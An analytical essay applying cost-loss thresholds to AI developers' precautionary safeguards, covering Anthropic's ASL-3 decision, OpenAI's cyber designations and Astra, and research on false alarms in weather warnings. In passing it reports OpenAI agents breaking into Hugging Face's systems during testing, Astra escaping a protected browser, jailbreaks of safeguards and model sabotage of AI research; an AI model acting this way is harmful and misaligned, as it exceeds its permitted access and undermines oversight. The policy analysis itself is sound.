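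Learning the result changed few people's estimates by much. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, the same change that evidence favouring safety by 1.5 to 1 would make to one person's estimate. The estimates also moved closer together, but the respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the result, so the result may not explain all of the change. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a future trial in which models raised the success rate from 5 to 25 per cent, the median rose to 0.7 per cent.

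The next table shows how much the prior matters by giving the evidence needed to get from each prior to each of the two thresholds.

| Prior | Threshold of 4.7% | Threshold of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 49 to 1 for danger | 2 to 1 for danger |
| 1% | 5 to 1 for danger | 5 to 1 for safety |
| 10% | 2 to 1 for safety | 55 to 1 for safety |
| 50% | 20 to 1 for safety | 500 to 1 for safety |

A developer can justify almost any decision by choosing a suitable prior, so it should write its prior down before the tests begin. Kaur wants developers to publish their prior odds and loss ratio along with the test results, so that outsiders can repeat the calculation with their own figures.

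A cheaper safeguard can settle some of these disagreements. At a threshold of 4.7 per cent and with no further evidence, the people with priors of 10 and 50 per cent would apply the safeguard and the other two would not. At 0.2 per cent, only the person with a prior of 0.1 per cent would decline it, and evidence of 2 to 1 for danger would change her mind. But people who agree to apply a safeguard may disagree about when to remove it. After a test that favoured safety by 10 to 1, the person with a prior of 1 per cent would drop the newer classifiers, while the person with a prior of 10 per cent would want evidence more than five times as strong.

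## Have AI developers acted before danger was shown?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both applied safeguards to models that they had not shown to be dangerous. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI with ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Each time, the company acknowledged that it lacked proof and described its decision as precautionary. The cost-loss rule would explain these decisions if the safeguards were a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent. But the companies may have had other reasons, and OpenAI has since taken much more burdensome precautions with Astra, also before it was sure of the danger.

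### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic was already developing the ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024, according to its policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model before Opus 4, was far enough below the threshold for weapons to need only ordinary protections, but it had improved on tests that stand in for steps in making a biological weapon. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that, after releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to protect its next most advanced model more strictly, even if it had not yet established that the model needed stricter protection. It wanted the safeguards ready before they became necessary, and it expected to improve them through use.

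The tests of Opus 4 made danger seem more likely but did not settle the question. The model did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the weapons-related tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, improved less, and Anthropic judged that it did not approach the threshold. Only Opus 4 received the designation, so the safeguards were apparently burdensome enough that Anthropic did not want them on every model.

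Anthropic kept these measures narrow. The capability threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the classifiers at first covered only biological ones. They were designed mainly against universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that reliably get round a model's protections. Anthropic thought an attacker would need help over a long period, so it did not try to block single, widely available facts such as the chemical formula for sarin. It also reviewed conversations afterwards, paid people who reported jailbreaks, and exempted some vetted organisations from the blocking. Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. One control limits the flow of data out of its systems, because a thief would have to move a very large file.

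Anthropic expected the classifiers to add "only moderate compute overhead" and to block legitimate requests in only a narrow range of traffic. Their compute overhead later fell to about 1 per cent, so using them in May 2025 took more compute than it would have a year later.

The decision was also less voluntary than Anthropic suggested when it called the move proactive and said that its policy allowed it to err on the side of caution. The policy required the stricter standard for any model that Anthropic had not determined to be sufficiently far below the threshold, so the company had little choice if it could not place Opus 4 that far below. Anthropic adopted this rule, which put the burden of proof on showing safety, in October 2024, before it published any figures for what the classifiers cost.

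### The dispute over the security standard

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security half of the ASL-3 Standard. The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning unusually skilled employees working for a foreign government, from the threats it covered. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated insiders".

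Greenblatt (2025), in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, welcomed the new protections but accused Anthropic of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" so that it could meet its own requirements. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that the standard no longer covered theft by employees with access to "systems that process model weights". He doubted that the change was small, because Anthropic had not explained that phrase and outsiders did not know how many employees could get such access.

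On its website, Anthropic calls the change a "minor revision". It gives its reasons in a changelog, reprinted in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The weapons threat that the standard addresses depends on many people using an unguarded model, and Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than a theft to lead to that. It added that few employees could steal the model, so they did not change the risk much. The standard also applies to models that can automate AI research, but the main worry with those is sabotage by the model itself, which generally doesn't require theft.

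In terms of the threshold formula, p* = C/(eL), Anthropic was arguing that the change would hardly reduce the measure's effectiveness, e. Narrowing a measure lowers its action threshold only if it cuts the cost by a larger proportion than the effectiveness. The table shows this with invented figures and a loss of $1 billion.

| Version of the measure | Cost | Share of loss averted | p* |
|---|---|---|---|
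| Full | $20m | 0.50 | 4% |
| Half the cost, nearly as effective | $10m | 0.45 | 2.2% |
| Half the cost, half as effective | $10m | 0.25 | 4% |
| Slightly cheaper, noticeably less effective | $18m | 0.40 | 4.5% |

Even when narrowing a measure lowers the threshold, the full measure may be the better choice. In the second row, the controls dropped by narrowing cost another $10 million and would prevent another $50 million in harm if the danger were real, so they are worth keeping when the probability of danger is above 20 per cent.

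Anthropic's explanation covers only the effectiveness of the excluded protections, not their cost, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the threshold fell. The claim about effectiveness is also questionable, because a thief who published the weights would give many people an unguarded model, which is the situation Anthropic is worried about. Theft by an insider may be much less likely than a jailbreak, but Anthropic can repair its classifiers after a jailbreak and cannot recall published weights.

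The changelog includes reasons for the new boundary but not for its timing. Greenblatt's complaint could be fair even if the narrower standard is the right one, because outsiders can rely less on a requirement that the company may revise a week before having to meet it.

### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run programs and carry out tasks with many steps. OpenAI treated the model as High capability in biology and chemistry, meaning that it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. The company wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this, but was activating the safeguards for that level anyway.

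The tests could understate or overstate a model's abilities. OpenAI treats their results as a lower bound because better prompting or more training might bring out abilities that its testers missed. But a model that can browse may look up the answers, in which case its score overstates what it can work out for itself. OpenAI had been preparing for the decision since at least June, when it set out plans for stronger safeguards, wider testing and additional security.

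OpenAI has kept the designation for later models, although the evidence remained mixed. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) compares several models with human experts. All the models beat the median expert on virology troubleshooting questions but did worse than the median expert on questions about common laboratory protocols. When deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI counts a refusal to answer as a success, so that a cautious model does not appear less capable than it is.

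GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI studied past incidents that caused severe harm and found that each had required discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. It chose a test for each of these skills.

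A model must pass all three tests to count as High, so failing even one was enough to help rule out earlier models. Passing all three does not prove that a model is High, because the hacking puzzles follow scripted paths, the consistency test covers only web applications, and the simulated networks have no defenders who might notice an intruder. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, so OpenAI could neither rule out the capability nor confirm it from these results.

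On two of the tests, GPT-5.3-Codex did little or no better than GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had judged not consistent enough for the High level. It did no better on the puzzles, and it succeeded 90 per cent of the time on the web applications, compared with 87 per cent for the older model. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102 and could easily be chance.

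OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and added classifiers that look for suspicious activity. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that the system reroutes high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, a weaker model, instead of blocking them. Users can regain full access by verifying their identity, and businesses can apply for a whole team. The company expected rerouting to affect a "very small portion of traffic", including some legitimate work.

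Rerouting a request after a false alarm does less harm than refusing it, because the user still gets an answer. In the earlier example of the newer classifiers, wrong refusals cost $5 million a year and computing cost $1 million, which gave a threshold of 1.2 per cent. If a weaker answer does only a fifth as much harm to the user as a refusal, the total cost falls to $2 million and the threshold to 0.4 per cent. This assumes that rerouting averts as much of the loss as refusing, but it will avert less if GPT-5.2 can also help an attacker.

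Verifying users involves a similar trade-off. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledges that restrictions have caused friction for people working in good faith, since a request to find vulnerabilities in code could come from its owner or an attacker. Letting verified users through reduces that friction, but it also makes the restrictions less effective if attackers can pass the identity check.

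### Astra and the price of a pause

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it would also slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required.

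This took much more computing and time than rerouting a few requests. Eleven days later, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone used roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the model activity it covered. OpenAI still had a significant number of Astra's training runs and evaluations on hold while it moved them to more secure systems. It had also stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind did not restart until 28 August.

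These measures were only partly a response to the uncertainty about Astra. Some weeks earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, not on Astra. OpenAI links the two-week pause to that incident. The uncertainty about Astra led more directly to the strictest security for work on the model and to monitoring whenever it used tools.

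The incident also gave OpenAI evidence that models could do damage without a malicious user, so the expected loss was larger and the harm could begin during development. The company stood to bear more of that loss itself, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were its own. Both changes lowered the threshold at which an expensive precaution was worthwhile for the company.

By 1 September, OpenAI had evidence that Astra met the Critical definition. In one test, the model found and used two previously unknown flaws. In another, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer running it. OpenAI planned to release Astra but restrict its advanced cyber abilities at first to a small group of testers. It warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, even outside cybersecurity.

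### What Anthropic stopped promising

Six months before this, Anthropic had withdrawn a promise to take costly measures of its own. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, which implied that the company would pause if it could not provide them. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to an exception in a footnote, which would have let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones.

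Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed the general commitment. Anthropic now promises to delay a model in only two situations, both involving systems that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. It will delay if it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and its safeguards fall short of theirs. By July, the company had added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but this does not oblige it to do so.

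Cost was one of the main reasons for the new policy. Anthropic (2026) writes that it had introduced the ASL-3 safeguards alone and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", but that this might not be true of the safeguards for more capable models, some of which might be impossible without help from governments or other developers. It therefore kept the ASL-3 protections regardless of what its rivals do, and turned the stricter measures into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised to try to match a rival's better safeguard if it could do so at a similar or lower cost.

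The company's other argument is that a pause by one developer achieves little if the rest continue. This argument weakens the case for expensive measures much more than the case for cheap ones. Suppose that 30 per cent of the harm averted by each step on the ladder of safeguards would happen anyway, through rivals' models. Every threshold then rises by the same proportion:

| Step | Threshold if rivals cause none of this harm | Threshold if rivals cause 30% of it |
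|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Classifiers | 1.7% | 2.4% |
| Restricted access | 27% | 39% |
| No release | 70% | 100% |

A developer with a 10 per cent estimate of danger would use classifiers in either case. Withholding the model would be worthwhile only if the developer were certain of the danger, and if rivals caused any more of the harm, even certainty would not be enough. This fits Anthropic's decision to keep the cheaper protections and make the others conditional. The result also depends heavily on the company's own estimate of how much of the harm its rivals would cause, which it has a commercial reason to set high.

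Williams and Freund accept that rivals are a real problem. They think that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, but they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also relay one of Anthropic's criticisms of its old policy, that the very costly measures triggered by a higher threshold gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached it. A low-cost safeguard creates less of this incentive.

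Anthropic had also found its thresholds harder to apply than expected. Quick biology tests could no longer rule out danger, but they could not confirm it either. The new policy keeps capability thresholds but relies on them less. It no longer sets a fixed list of controls for each future level, and instead calls for a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic must also explain in regular Risk Reports whether the benefits of its models justify their risks.

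Two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic dealt with a similar doubt about automated AI research. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the relevant threshold, but acknowledged that it was becoming harder to rule out a crossing with confidence. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Writing such a report is far less burdensome than delaying a release.

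### Was it because the safeguards were cheap?

Neither company gave a probability of danger or a cost-loss ratio when it explained these decisions. "Cannot rule out" could mean a chance of 1 per cent or 40 per cent. Anthropic describes its Risk Reports as documents that "quantify risk", but the policy's list of required contents does not include a probability. One can therefore compare the decisions with the rule only in broad terms.

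The companies' actions fit the broad pattern fairly well. Both adopted narrow, relatively cheap safeguards on weak evidence, and Anthropic refused to promise expensive ones. Anthropic came closest to stating the rule in its remark about reasonable costs, but it wrote that nine months after releasing Opus 4 and had not given low cost as its reason at the time.

Astra fits the rule less easily because OpenAI accepted large costs while it was still unsure about the model. Companies may therefore use a safeguard before danger is shown even when it isn't cheap. The rule can accommodate this, since a higher probability of harm or a larger loss would justify a higher cost. But without published figures, one can choose numbers that make almost any decision consistent with the rule. The pattern is therefore only weak evidence that either company reasoned this way.

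In 2025, Anthropic gave practice as its reason for acting early. Practice justifies early action partly by offsetting the cost of a safeguard. If using the classifiers early teaches a company something worth $3 million, a $6 million safeguard has a net cost of $3 million, and the threshold for using it is halved. Practice explains the first use of a safeguard better than its continued use, because a company has less to learn each time, though both companies kept their biological safeguards in place on later models.

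Reputation may have mattered too. When Anthropic released Opus 4, its policy was voluntary, and the only penalty for breaking it was damage to the company's reputation, according to *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A company that fears such damage bears more of the loss from a miss, which lowers its private threshold. But companies mostly gain reputation from precautions that outsiders can see. Outsiders could see Opus 4's ASL-3 label, but hardly any could check which employees the security standard covered.

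Competition discourages developers from adopting safeguards that delay a release. It can also affect who gets access to a model. OpenAI said one reason to get its own model to defenders quickly was that it expected many models with strong cyber abilities to be widely available soon, including some that anyone could download.

Legal requirements cannot explain the earliest decision, because the United States had no binding rules for frontier AI in May 2025. By February 2026, governments had begun requiring developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and California's SB-53 penalises a company for breaking its own framework. A developer whose framework requires safeguards whenever it cannot rule out a danger now has a legal reason to apply them, whatever they cost.

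## What follows if most designations prove unnecessary?

A developer that adds safeguards whenever it cannot rule out a danger will often add them to harmless models, even when its probability estimates are accurate. Of the models it correctly judges 10 per cent likely to have a dangerous capability, nine in ten do not have it. If it designates only models like these, its false alarm ratio, the share of designations that are false alarms, is 90 per cent.

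The ratio also depends on how many models are well above the threshold. Suppose developers assess 1,000 models over several years, and that the newer classifiers cost $6 million per model and avert $500 million of harm if the model is dangerous. The action threshold is then 1.2 per cent, as before. The spread of probabilities in this table is invented:

| Probability of danger | Models | Dangerous models | Cost of safeguards | Harm averted |
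|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 800 | 4 | $4.8bn | $2bn |
| 2% | 150 | 3 | $0.9bn | $1.5bn |
| 20% | 50 | 10 | $0.3bn | $5bn |

The developers should designate the 200 models in the last two rows. Only 13 of these are dangerous, so the false alarm ratio is 93.5 per cent, but the safeguards cost $1.2 billion and avert $6.5 billion of harm. If the developers designated only the 50 models at 20 per cent, the ratio would fall to 80 per cent. They would save $900 million on safeguards but allow another $1.5 billion of harm.

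The 187 false alarms are not errors under the cost-loss rule. Each wastes $6 million, but each correct designation saves $494 million after the cost of the safeguards, enough to cover 82 false alarms. As a group, the designations are worth their cost as long as the false alarm ratio is below 98.8 per cent, which is 100 per cent minus the threshold. A group can pass this test even if some of its designations were not worthwhile. Designating all 1,000 models would give a ratio of 98.3 per cent, just inside the limit, but protecting the 800 models in the first row would cost $2.8 billion more than it saved.

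Someone who suspects that the developers' probabilities are too high can check them against outcomes, but this takes many cases. If each model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, ten harmless models in a row are unsurprising. The chance of an unbroken run of harmless models doesn't fall below 5 per cent until the run reaches 29.

It is also hard to establish whether a designation was necessary. A weather service can look for a tornado's damage the next day, but a developer can rarely prove that a model lacked a capability. If a safeguard stops every attack, the result looks like a false alarm. According to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), US forecasters count a tornado warning as false if they cannot confirm whether there was a tornado. Under a similar convention, nearly every designation would count as a false alarm.

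### The shepherd's threshold

False alarms do more damage if people stop responding to warnings. In 2004, Roulston and Smith added this possibility to the cost-loss model, using Aesop's fable of the shepherd boy who cried wolf. They suppose that six villagers each lose an hour's work, worth $10, when they run to help him, and that a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each. The cost-loss ratio is 60/600, or 0.1. An honest boy should therefore call for help whenever he thinks there is at least a 10 per cent chance of a wolf. As many as nine in ten of his calls could then be false alarms, but the villagers in the fable stopped responding after two or three.

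The model has a compliance rate, q, which is the share of people who act on a warning. If the boy warns when the probability of a wolf is p, the expected expense is:

qC + (1 − q)pL

In their simplest version, Roulston and Smith assume that the compliance rate equals the warning threshold, w. If the boy warns at 10 per cent, 10 per cent of the villagers come, and if he warns at 60 per cent, 60 per cent come. They also assume that every forecast probability from 0 to 1 is equally common. Writing c for the cost-loss ratio, the best threshold is the positive solution of:

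3w² − 4cw + 2c − 1 = 0

When protection is almost free, c is close to 0 and w is 1/√3, or about 58 per cent. The next table shows why. A lower threshold covers more of the losses but persuades fewer people to act. (Under these assumptions, the share of losses that follow a warning is 1 − w².)

| Warning threshold | Share of people who act | Share of losses that follow a warning | Share of losses averted |
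|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 99% | 10% |
| 30% | 30% | 91% | 27% |
| 58% | 58% | 66% | 38% |
| 80% | 80% | 36% | 29% |
| 95% | 95% | 10% | 9% |

Cost has little effect on this threshold, which is 58 per cent when protection is free, 59 per cent at the villagers' ratio of 0.1 and 67 per cent at a ratio of 0.5. The ordinary rule gives thresholds of 0, 10 and 50 per cent. If people behaved this way, making protection cheaper would barely lower the probability at which to warn them.

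Roulston and Smith also modelled users who were more tolerant of false alarms. In one case, with a cost-loss ratio of 0.01, about 40 per cent of people would act on warnings issued at a probability of 1 per cent, and about 79 per cent would act on warnings issued at 30 per cent. The best threshold is then about 30 per cent, which cuts the average expense by just over half compared with a threshold of 1 per cent.

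The gain is much smaller for rare events, which forecasters can seldom predict with confidence. If users are also very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold saves less than 5 per cent. These users respond only to near-certain forecasts, which forecasters can hardly ever issue, so most of the loss occurs whatever the threshold. Roulston and Smith think Britain's 60 per cent threshold for early warnings may be such a case, and if so, setting it that high achieves little.

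They chose the link between threshold and compliance for its simplicity and call the real relationship "poorly understood". People may, for example, copy their neighbours or remember only the most recent false alarms. The figures of 58 and 30 per cent therefore illustrate a possible effect, and estimating its actual size would require evidence about real people.

### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

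About three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms, which makes them a good case for studying the effects of unnecessary warnings. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from tornadoes from 1986 onwards in parts of the country with different false alarm ratios. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between areas), expected deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher and expected injuries 14 to 32 per cent higher. This evidence is indirect because casualty records do not show who heard a warning and ignored it.

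For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed 804 people by telephone about what they had done, within weeks of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010. The study estimated that a 10-percentage-point increase in a county's false alarm ratio reduced the odds of taking any protective action by about 18 per cent.

It is unclear why, because nearly two-thirds of interviewees rated false alarms as very rare or nonexistent in their area, although more than half of warnings were false alarms in most areas. People's estimates of how common false alarms were did not predict what they did. Only 11 per cent of the households sampled took part, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result.

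Lim and colleagues did not find the effect in a larger study. They surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States online in 2016 and matched their answers to county records. On average, people put the local false alarm ratio at 39 per cent when it was about 87 per cent. The true ratio did not predict whether they had acted on a past warning, and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. After a false alarm, people mostly reported relief and were no angrier than during the warning. About 58 per cent said they would be more likely to follow future warnings, although 44 per cent said they would be more critical of them.

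Warnings can also lose their effect for other reasons. In Ukraine, the public's response to air raid alerts and the government's communications prevented as many as 45 per cent of casualties in the first months of the war, according to University of Michigan's *Researchers find lifesaving impact of early warning systems in Ukraine* (2023). The alerts became less effective as the war went on, but people may have grown tired or become used to the danger without thinking the alerts were false.

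Experiments can separate these causes by changing only the false alarms. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, did this with a game about salting roads, which LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, describes in detail. The analysis covers 354 students, who decided on each of 60 nights whether to salt a town's roads for $1,000 or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. The action threshold was therefore 20 per cent. A computer advised different groups to salt at different probabilities, and half of the groups that received advice also saw the probability of frost. The table gives the average expected expense per night:

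| Advice to salt at | False alarm ratio | Advice only | Advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | $1,042 | $997 |

Students who received only advice, issued at a 10 per cent threshold, did no better than students who received none. This is some evidence that too many false alarms make advice useless. But raising the threshold from 20 to 30 per cent, as Roulston and Smith's model would recommend, made no significant difference to the students' decisions, their trust or how often they followed the advice. Showing them the probability helped more. At the correct threshold of 20 per cent, it closed about 45 per cent of the gap between their average expense and the best possible expense of $920.

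The false alarm ratios in this experiment ranged only from 53 to 68 per cent, so it cannot show what people would do at 90 per cent or more. Giving people probabilities can also discourage worthwhile precautions when the threshold is low. In an earlier version of the game, with a threshold of 17 per cent, students who saw a probability between about 17 and 23 per cent salted less often than students who saw only a temperature forecast. Salting was worthwhile on those nights, but the chance of frost apparently seemed too small to bother with.

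Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, found a larger benefit from probabilities. Their subjects played 100 rounds in which they could pay to avoid a possible loss of 100 tokens. When protection cost 75 tokens and was worth buying, subjects bought it 62 per cent of the time if they received only a recommendation, 88 per cent if they received only the probability, and 82 per cent if they received both. Forecasts that turned out wrong made subjects less willing to follow later ones, especially when they received only recommendations.

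The loss of trust affected only advice to depart from what people would have done without a forecast. When protection cost 75 tokens, the best choice without a forecast was to go unprotected, so people who lost trust in the advice protected themselves less. When it cost 25 tokens, the best choice was to buy protection, and these people bought it more often. Losing trust in a developer's tests might likewise make people more attached to a safeguard that is cheap enough to use by default.

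### Whose support does a safeguard need?

A classifier on a developer's own servers blocks a request whether or not the user believes the model is dangerous. It does not depend on the public's compliance, so Roulston and Smith's reason for waiting until the danger is 30 or 58 per cent likely does not apply. That reason could apply if the developer needed others to act, for example if it asked software companies to fix flaws urgently before it released a model that might exploit them. If most of these requests proved unnecessary, the companies might respond more slowly to the next one.

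Even a safeguard that works automatically needs support from the people who pay for it or put up with it. Employees have to follow the security rules, customers can move to a less restricted model, and legislators can refuse to require safeguards or repeal laws that do. The tornado studies measured whether people act on warnings, not whether they continue to support the service that issues them.

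*Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, a laboratory study by Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee, addresses this question more directly because its subjects decided how much to pay for warnings of different quality. When the danger was improbable, they did not lower their offers enough to reflect the higher cost of false alarms. People may therefore support a warning system with many false alarms, at least before they have lived with it.

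One can include lost support in the expense table as an extra cost, T, that arises only after a false alarm. The expected expense of protecting rises by (1 − p)T, and the threshold becomes:

p* = (C + T)/(eL + T)

For the newer classifiers, C is $6 million and eL is $500 million. If each false alarm costs another $5 million in lost support, the threshold rises from 1.2 to 2.2 per cent, and at $50 million it rises to 10.2 per cent. A developer that worries about its credibility should therefore wait for somewhat more evidence, but it should wait until danger is likely only if it expects false alarms to be very expensive.

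Misses damage trust as well. Lim and colleagues cite earlier research in which both false alarms and undetected tornadoes reduced trust in the US National Weather Service. If a developer would lose M in support after leaving a dangerous model unprotected, M belongs in the denominator:

p* = (C + T)/(eL + T + M)

With T at $5 million and M at $500 million, the threshold is 1.1 per cent, slightly lower than if the developer had ignored trust. Concern about trust can therefore favour acting over waiting, and a developer that mentions only the trust it could lose through false alarms leaves out the trust it could lose by failing to act on a real danger.

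The size of T depends on what people notice. Customers will seldom learn that a designation was unnecessary, but they notice when a model refuses a harmless request. Someone who makes 20 requests a day would be wrongly refused about every 13 days at the older classifiers' rate of one in 260, and about every 100 days at the newer rate of one in 2,000. Biologists and security researchers would probably be refused more often, and legislators may well ask them whether the safeguards are reasonable. Reducing wrong refusals therefore lowers T as well as C.

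Transparency may also preserve support. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises that transparency from agencies can reduce scepticism and increase trust in the warning and its source. For an AI developer, this would include stating whether a designation is a claim about the model or a decision about how to handle it.

### "Is dangerous" and "is treated as dangerous"

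Philosophers of science disagreed in the 1950s about whether these two things can be kept apart. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists cannot accept a hypothesis without making a value judgment. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner would demand more confidence that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

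The action threshold expresses the same point in numbers. But "accept" is an odd word to use when a safeguard imposes little burden, because a developer with a threshold of 1.2 per cent would accept that a model is dangerous while thinking it 98 per cent likely to be harmless.

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists should report how probable hypotheses are rather than accept or reject them, because different people will use the same hypothesis for different decisions. A doctor about to give a child a polio vaccine needs to be surer that it contains no active virus than a vet about to give it to a monkey. Both could use the same probability that the vaccine is free of active virus, but no single verdict on it would suit them both.

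Developers have this problem within a single company. On the ladder of safeguards described earlier, a 10 per cent chance of danger justifies classifiers but not restricted access. Managers may restrict access unnecessarily if evaluators report that the model "is dangerous", or leave out the classifiers if evaluators report that it is not. If evaluators report the 10 per cent chance itself, managers can make the right decision about both safeguards.

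Rudner anticipated the suggestion that scientists could just report probabilities. He objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 10 per cent has already accepted a hypothesis, namely that the probability is 10 per cent. One can answer that being 10 per cent confident of a claim is different from accepting a second claim about that confidence. But evaluators of AI models have to make value judgments before they can produce a number. They must decide, for example, what counts as significant help to an attacker and whether to score a refusal as a success, as OpenAI does.

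A developer may take precautions that aren't justified if it allows for the same risk twice. Suppose an evaluator believes that the chance of danger is 0.5 per cent but reports 2 per cent to be on the safe side. A manager with a threshold of 1.2 per cent will then apply the classifiers, spending $6 million to avert an expected $2.5 million of harm. The threshold already reflects that a miss is much worse than a false alarm, so the evaluator should report a best estimate and point out any results from tests designed to err towards danger.

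A developer's wording also affects how its record looks later. If it announces that each model with a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous "is dangerous", about nine in ten of these announcements will be false. It can avoid this by announcing that it is treating each model as dangerous, which remains true even if the model proves harmless.

But careful wording may not be enough to keep people's trust. Bolton and Katok told some subjects exactly how they had derived their recommendations from the costs and probabilities, and found little evidence that this explanation could replace giving the probability. A developer that calls a designation "precautionary" without giving a number may have the same problem. The probability alone could also mislead, since LeClerc's students took too few precautions when they saw a low one. Announcing both the probability and the threshold is probably safest,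 for example a 2 per cent chance that the model has the capability and a 1.2 per cent threshold for using the safeguard.

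## When does the threshold rule give the wrong answer?

If a dangerous model would cause a loss of $1 billion, the newer classifiers are worth using when the chance of danger is at least 1.2 per cent. If it would cause a loss of $1 trillion, they are worth using at 0.0012 per cent, or about 1 in 83,000. The threshold approaches zero as the loss grows, so anyone who can describe a terrible enough danger seems able to justify a safeguard without evidence.

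### Enormous losses

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger asks Pascal for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal, and promises to use magic powers to give him an extra 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. Pascal puts the chance of this at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The expected reward is then 100 happy days, compared with the one he would give up, so he hands over the wallet. If Pascal had been more sceptical, the mugger could have promised more.

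It is hard to avoid this result without accepting another strange one. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2020) describe a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers a series of trades, each of which multiplies the number of years by ten and reduces the chance of getting them by 0.1 per cent. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in a billion trillion of living any longer. To avoid this, one must either refuse some trade that offers a vastly better prize for a tiny extra risk, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

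The same problem arises with losses. If L has no limit, the threshold rule can justify a guaranteed cost of any size to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently bad outcome. We could limit L, but then making a disaster a thousand times larger would hardly matter if its loss were already close to the limit.

The number of people alive today does provide a practical limit. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses the value of about $10 million that US policymakers place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per person. If the risk is spread over twenty years, spending about 5 per cent of output a year to reduce it could be worthwhile, depending on how well the spending works. In most of Jones's scenarios, spending at least 1 per cent of output a year is worthwhile even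 if future generations count for nothing.

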